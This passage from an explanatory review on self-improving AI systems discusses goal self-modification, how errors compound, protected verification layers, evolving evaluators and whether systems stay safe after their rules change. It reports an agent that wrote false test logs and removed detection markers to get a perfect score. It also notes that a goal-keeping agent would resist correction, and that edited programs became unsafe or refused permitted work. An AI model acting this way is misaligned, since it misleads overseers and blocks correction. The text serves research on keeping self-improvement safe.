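None of these figures measures a closed improvement operator, one that works without outside help. People at Anthropic still direct the research, and according to METR, AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. The company also keeps hiring and buying chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips grew more than threefold. Their definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds all such inputs fixed, and no laboratory has run an experiment under that condition.

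Removing the people could change *r* in either direction. It would eliminate the wait for human review, but also the judgement people use to choose research directions or reject a bad change. If the operator still accepted harmful changes at the same rate per change, working twice as fast would double the number it accepted each year.

Small experiments come closer to a closed operator because people fix the language model, the tasks and the number of rounds in advance. These experiments have not shown compounding either. In the hyperagent experiments, letting the transferred improvers keep changing themselves added almost nothing.

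## When the system can change its own goal or acceptance rule

In the experiments described so far, people chose the standard and the system could not change it. If it could, its score might rise without the system improving. A coding agent that solves 60 of its 100 stored tasks could reach 100% by deleting the 40 it fails. It could also replace its goal and then steadily improve at a task nobody gave it.

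### Three ways to value the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would choose to change its own goal. At each step, their agent chooses an action and either a new policy or a new utility function, which determines how its next version will decide.

Their example is an agent that plays chess by sending moves as text and receives rewards between 0 and 1. A bug lets it send a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose the agent values each step's reward at 0.9 times the one before, so the most it can earn is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. By its present utility function, it expects 6 if it keeps its goal. If it sends the command, it expects only 2, because its next version will have no reason to play well. Whether it sends the command depends on how it values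 the future:

| Agent | How it values the future | Keep the goal | Change the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | By whatever utility function it will have at the time | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | By its present utility function, assuming it will go on choosing as it does now | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | By its present utility function, allowing for how its later versions will choose | 6 | 2 |

The hedonistic agent sends the command. The ignorant agent is indifferent, so it might send the command by accident or damage itself in some other way. The realistic agent keeps its goal.

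Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts is also optimal by the original utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. The proof goes one step at a time. If the present version acts optimally, it does not choose a successor that would act worse after some possible observation, because that successor has a lower expected utility. Bill Hibbard had proved a weaker result in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), for an agent that modifies itself only if it expects a strict gain. The newer theorem also covers agents that choose arbitrarily between equally good options.

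The Gödel machine is a realistic agent in this sense because it uses its current utility function to evaluate a rewrite, including the rewrite's later consequences.

The theorem does not stop the chess agent from tampering with the chess program so that it sends high rewards for lost games. That changes what the agent observes and leaves its utility function alone. Keeping the original goal also has costs, which Everitt and colleagues list:

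- If the designers specified the wrong utility function, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it.
- If the agent is supposed to learn its goal over time, it may turn itself into an agent that has stopped learning.
- If the designers make it try uncertain actions in order to learn about the world, it may remove that habit, because exploring usually lowers expected utility.

### How small mistakes can grow

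A realistic agent keeps its goal only if it always finds the best action. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) studies an agent that may choose an action up to ε worse than the best one in expected discounted reward. It proves that this agent's performance can deteriorate exponentially.

Choosing a successor is an action, with the same tolerance for error as the system's other actions. Because future losses are discounted, a successor that will fail only in the distant future adds very little to the expected loss today, so choosing it can fall within that tolerance.

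Their proof includes a simple construction. At each step, the agent earns 1 if it works and 0 if it idles. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a perfect agent is worth 10. Let ε be 0.1, or 1% of that. The first version works and chooses a second version, which works and chooses a third, and so on up to version 44. Version 45 and all its successors idle forever. At the start, this plan loses 10 × 0.9^44, or about 0.097, which is within the tolerance. But the loss grows as the idle versions get closer:

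| At the start of step | Future reward lost, out of 10 | Largest loss the theorem allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 11 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| 21 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| 31 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 41 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| 45 | 10 | 10 |

A loss of δ at step *t* is worth γ^(*t*−1) × δ at step 1. This discounted loss must not exceed ε, so δ can be as large as ε/γ^(*t*−1), up to the maximum possible reward of 1/(1 − γ). The limit on δ grows by about 11% per step if γ is 0.9 and by about 1% if γ is 0.99, so the performance of an agent that discounts future reward more heavily can decay faster.

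If the agent could not modify itself, its designers could require its one policy to stay within 0.1 of the best in every situation, including step 45. Because this agent can modify itself, the requirement applies only to the first version's choice, and later versions can be much worse.

The loss never exceeds 0.1 under the agent's own discounting. The loss matters to people who care about step 45 as much as step 1 and added the discount only because planning far ahead is difficult. The theorem also describes the worst case, in which the agent can choose any successor, all its errors do lasting harm and nobody corrects it. Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would decay like this.

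They also studied agents that always choose the best action by their own lights but have slightly wrong information. These agents' losses do not grow over time:

| What is wrong | Limit on the loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The utility function is off by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 out of 10, if ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9 |
| The predicted probabilities are off by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.7 out of 10, with the same values |
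| The agent discounts the future too heavily | Depends on both discount factors | 8.5 out of 20, if the agent uses 0.9 instead of 0.95 |

Such an agent judges every successor by the same slightly wrong standard and never chooses one that is worse by that standard, so its loss does not grow. The loss can still be large, however. In the last example, the agent takes about seven steps of immediate reward and gives up all later reward.

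### Why an old certificate does not cover a new rule

Most self-improving systems accept a change if it raises a score, without calculating utilities. A change to the acceptance rule can make that score misleading.

Suppose a candidate version of the coding agent has a better search tool, but also a new acceptance rule that tests later changes on 20 tasks instead of 20,000. Testing under the old rule correctly shows that the candidate solves more tasks than the incumbent. But this result covers only the candidate's own performance, so it gives no reason to trust the changes that the new version will later accept after testing them on 20 tasks.

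A system can also go in circles if its standard keeps changing. Suppose version A is better at short tasks and version B is better at long ones. If the system tests them on long tasks, it replaces A with B. If it then switches to testing on short tasks, it replaces B with A. Each replacement was correct under the rule in force at the time, but the system has made no progress.

For this reason, SGM's guarantee for a whole run assumes that the score stays the same. In their revised paper, Wu and colleagues put the acceptance rule in a "protected verification layer" that candidates cannot rewrite or bypass. This layer also includes the evaluator, access to the test data, the code that issues certificates and the record of the error budget. People can still change the layer, but they must argue separately that the new rule is valid and deduct the error budget already used under the old one. If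 the old rule has used 3 percentage points of a 5-point budget, the new one has 2 left.

The drawback of this protection is that the system cannot improve part of its own improvement operator. The improver may learn to propose much better changes, but the system will still judge them with the same tasks and the same kind of test. If those tasks leave out something users care about, self-improvement will not add it. The guarantee also depends on the protected layer executing its rule correctly in practice.

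The Gödel machine has no protected part, because its proofs cover the later effects of changing its own acceptance rule. SGM cannot do the same by running more of its usual tests, because they compare how well two versions do their tasks now, not what each version will later accept. But the Gödel machine's approach requires a system that can prove how a new rule will affect future rewards, and nobody has built one.

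### An evaluator that changes between epochs

*The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović et al., 2026) argues that a fixed evaluator limits self-improvement, because some tasks, such as writing papers, have no benchmark, and others have benchmarks that agents eventually master or learn to exploit. The paper's system, the RQGM, therefore improves its evaluators along with its agents. It is named after the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, that species have to keep adapting because their competitors do.

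The RQGM uses the same kind of archive search as the Huxley-Gödel Machine. Each version in the archive contains agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge their work and a meta-agent that edits the code. The search proceeds in periods called epochs:

1. One evaluator judges all the agents' work for the whole epoch, without any changes.
2. Meanwhile, the system creates new evaluators and tests them on examples that have known answers, such as papers that a conference accepted or rejected.
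3. At the end of the epoch, a new evaluator replaces the current one only if it has a higher score on those examples, by a conservatively low estimate.
4. After a replacement, the system erases every result that depended on the old evaluator and keeps the rest.

The last step applies the principle that old evidence does not carry over to a new standard. To limit repeated evaluations, the system rescores an old version only when the search needs its score, and it spaces the replacements increasingly far apart. If it considers replacements after 100, 200, 400 and 800 evaluations, it redoes at most 1,500 evaluations in total. Rescoring everything after each of the 800 evaluations would take about 320,000.

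The RQGM's guarantees are modest. The theory of the Huxley-Gödel Machine applies within each epoch but not across epochs. If the estimates of the evaluators' accuracy are off by at most 2 points, a replacement can be at most 4 points less accurate than the evaluator it replaces. This bound covers only accuracy on the examples with known answers, which the system cannot change. The system also cannot change the replacement rule or the scoring code, so the RQGM still has a protected layer, which now contains the standard for judging evaluators instead of the evaluator itself.

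The best evidence for this design comes from programming, where ordinary tests can check the final result. The RQGM's coding agent solved 82.1% of tasks held out from the search, compared with 75.0% for an agent from a search with fixed evaluators. The evolving code reviewer supplied an extra signal during the search but had no part in this final test.

The results for writing papers are harder to interpret. Four automated reviewers judged papers by the best RQGM writer and by a writer from a search with a fixed evaluator:

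| Reviewer | Accepted papers, fixed evaluator | Accepted papers, RQGM |
|---|---|---|
| An existing reviewer from Sakana AI | 1% | 5% |
| A reviewer from the hyperagent experiments | 12% | 40% |
| A reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators | 64% | 86% |
| The RQGM's own reviewer | 10% | 31% |
| Average | 21.8% | 40.5% |

Every reviewer accepted more of the RQGM writer's papers than the baseline's. Without the RQGM's own reviewer, the average acceptance rates would still be about 44% and 26%. But one reviewer accepted 5% of the RQGM writer's papers and another accepted 86%, so at least one of them is a very poor judge. No human reviewed the papers, so the writer may have learned to write better papers, or only papers that language models like. The search that produced the best writer also used about five times as many tokens as the baseline, though another RQGM writer averaged 38.8%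 with about the same number of tokens as the baseline.

For mathematical proofs, the best RQGM agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, compared with 4.07 for a system designed by people. The standard errors were about 0.4, so this difference could easily be due to chance, and it disappeared when Iacob and colleagues left out the RQGM's own grader.

### When the evaluator and the system change together

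If an evaluator develops alongside the agents it judges, they may come to share faults. The reviewer from the search with fixed evaluators accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. A writer could exploit this kind of bias without improving, and a new reviewer with the same bias would not detect this.

Iacob and colleagues tried to correct the bias by rewarding later reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that the replaced reviewers had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of the RQGM writers' papers and 32% of the papers in the human dataset. It agreed with 80% of the conference's decisions, a lower share than the more lenient reviewer.

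Equal acceptance rates are the right result only if the AI-written papers are as good as the human ones, which nobody checked. The reward counts every rejection of a collected paper as correct, whatever the paper's quality. It also changes the standard for choosing reviewers, so their scores can no longer be compared across epochs.

Pu and colleagues warn that when a system revises its evaluation criteria, a higher score may reflect a change in what the criteria measure. This is clearly possible, but there is little direct evidence of how often it happens, because few systems can revise their own criteria. The best-documented failures come from systems with fixed criteria.

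### A check that the agent defeated

The Darwin Gödel Machine could not edit its evaluator, but one of its agents still got around a check. Sakana AI noticed that agents sometimes reported using tools they had not used. For example, one agent wrote a false log of its code passing tests that it had never run. The log became part of the agent's context, so the agent later treated the code as tested.

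The researchers then asked the system to fix this fault and scored its attempts. The score relied on markers in the agents' output that showed whether they had really used a tool. Many of the resulting changes addressed the problem. But one agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this, so the check could no longer detect faked tool use.

This is similar to the chess agent that tampers with its rewards. The scoring rule didn't change, but the agent controlled the evidence the rule used. A protected layer therefore has to cover how the system collects evidence as well as the rule that judges it.

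The archive's record of changes made this trick easy to detect, but a subtler one could be harder to recognize even with a complete record.

### Failures that persist after the standard changes

Sometimes the standard changes for a good reason, such as a new security requirement. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether self-improving systems stop using versions that have become unsafe after such a change.

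In the experiments, a language model repeatedly edits a small program that must respect permissions, for example when it opens files or uses tools. The language model does not change, and the first program is always correct. A separate record shows what each program does. A program is unsafe if it does something without permission. A fully correct program is safe and also completes the work it is allowed to do, so a program that refuses everything does not pass.

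One typical edit saves time by caching the user's permission and checking it again only when the user's access token changes. This is safe under the original rules. Then the service introduces delegated permission, which another party can revoke without changing the token. The edited program keeps acting after permission is revoked, while the original program remains safe because it checks every time.

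Zhang and colleagues did 72 runs, 24 with each of three language models, and introduced changes like this after four rounds of editing. In the runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, 22 of the 24 current programs became unsafe, although all had passed every test under the old rules. The programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct. The original programs remained correct in every run.

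Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the systems would recover. In 48 runs with an archive, they compared systems that kept their old scores with systems that retested their stored programs under the new rules. Both made 60 edits.

| Final program | Old scores | Refreshed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the main tests | 22 of 48 | 0 of 48 |
| Fully correct on the main tests | 7 of 48 | 48 of 48 |
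| Unsafe on separately written tests | 25 of 48 | 3 of 48 |
| Fully correct on separately written tests | 6 of 48 | 43 of 48 |

In all 22 unsafe cases, the archive already contained a correct program, but the system selected the unsafe one because it had a high score under the old rules. The systems needed new scores rather than a better improver. Even after rescoring, the separately written tests found a few unsafe programs, so retesting can miss unsafe programs if its tests are incomplete.

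It matters which programs the system retests. When it retested only the programs it was about to edit, 22 of the 72 runs still ended with an unsafe program in use. When it instead retested the programs it was about to run, none of the final programs was unsafe on the main tests.

Unsafe programs can also persist when the rules stay the same. Most acceptance rules keep the current program if they reject every candidate, which makes sense only if the current program is acceptable. When the models started from 42 programs that had already failed, GPT-5.6 Sol's first two proposals both failed in 6 cases, and Claude's both failed in 8. The usual rule left the unsafe program running in all 14 cases, while a rule that returned to the original program restored safety every time. If the original program also fails the current tests, the system can look for an older version that passes, or stop until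 it has one.

Repairs may also work better when the language model edits the original program instead of the current one. In another experiment with 42 failed programs, 14 were still unsafe after six rounds of edits to the current program, compared with only one when the model edited the original. The advantage varied by model and was largest for Qwen3 Coder.

Self-improvement still helped with these precautions in place. With either full testing or a return to an older version that had passed, all the final programs in the main study were correct and cost over 43% less to run than the originals. That saving excludes the cost of testing, which could exceed the saving if the system uses a program only briefly.

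Zhang and colleagues studied small programs with reliable tests and known rules. Pu and colleagues describe a less controlled case, an experiment by Roesner and Kohno on the hyperagent system. Some of the practice tasks used websites with self-signed security certificates, so the meta-agent added a lasting instruction to skip certificate checks. Later versions inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks, even after further rounds on a clean set of tasks.

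### Fixed and revisable standards

The case for a fixed standard is strongest when people know what they want and can test it. A fixed standard makes scores from different steps comparable and makes it possible for a statistical guarantee to cover a whole run. It also prevents the system from making itself look better by choosing an easier test.

But mistakes in a fixed standard remain there. Suppose 10% of the human decisions that the RQGM uses to judge its reviewers are wrong. A perfect reviewer would agree with only 90% of them, so a reviewer that imitated some of the mistakes could score higher and replace it. As reviewers approach 90% agreement, the examples become less useful for identifying the better one. Iacob and colleagues accept that examples with known answers may limit how good an evaluator can become, which is one reason they added the reward for rejecting AI-written papers.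 But that reward introduced an assumption that no human judgement had confirmed.

A protected layer stops the system from changing its acceptance rule but still lets people correct a rule that was wrong from the start. A realistic agent of the kind that Everitt and colleagues describe also keeps its goal from drifting, because it expects a new goal to lead to worse results by the old one. It would have the same reason to prevent its designers from changing the goal, even to correct a mistake.

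Letting a system revise its own evaluators can make sense where no good test exists, as long as something outside the system's control can show whether the new evaluator is better. Iacob and colleagues had such a check for programming, and the results were encouraging. For writing papers, they had past decisions about human-written papers but no human judgement of the new papers, so it is unclear whether the system improved.
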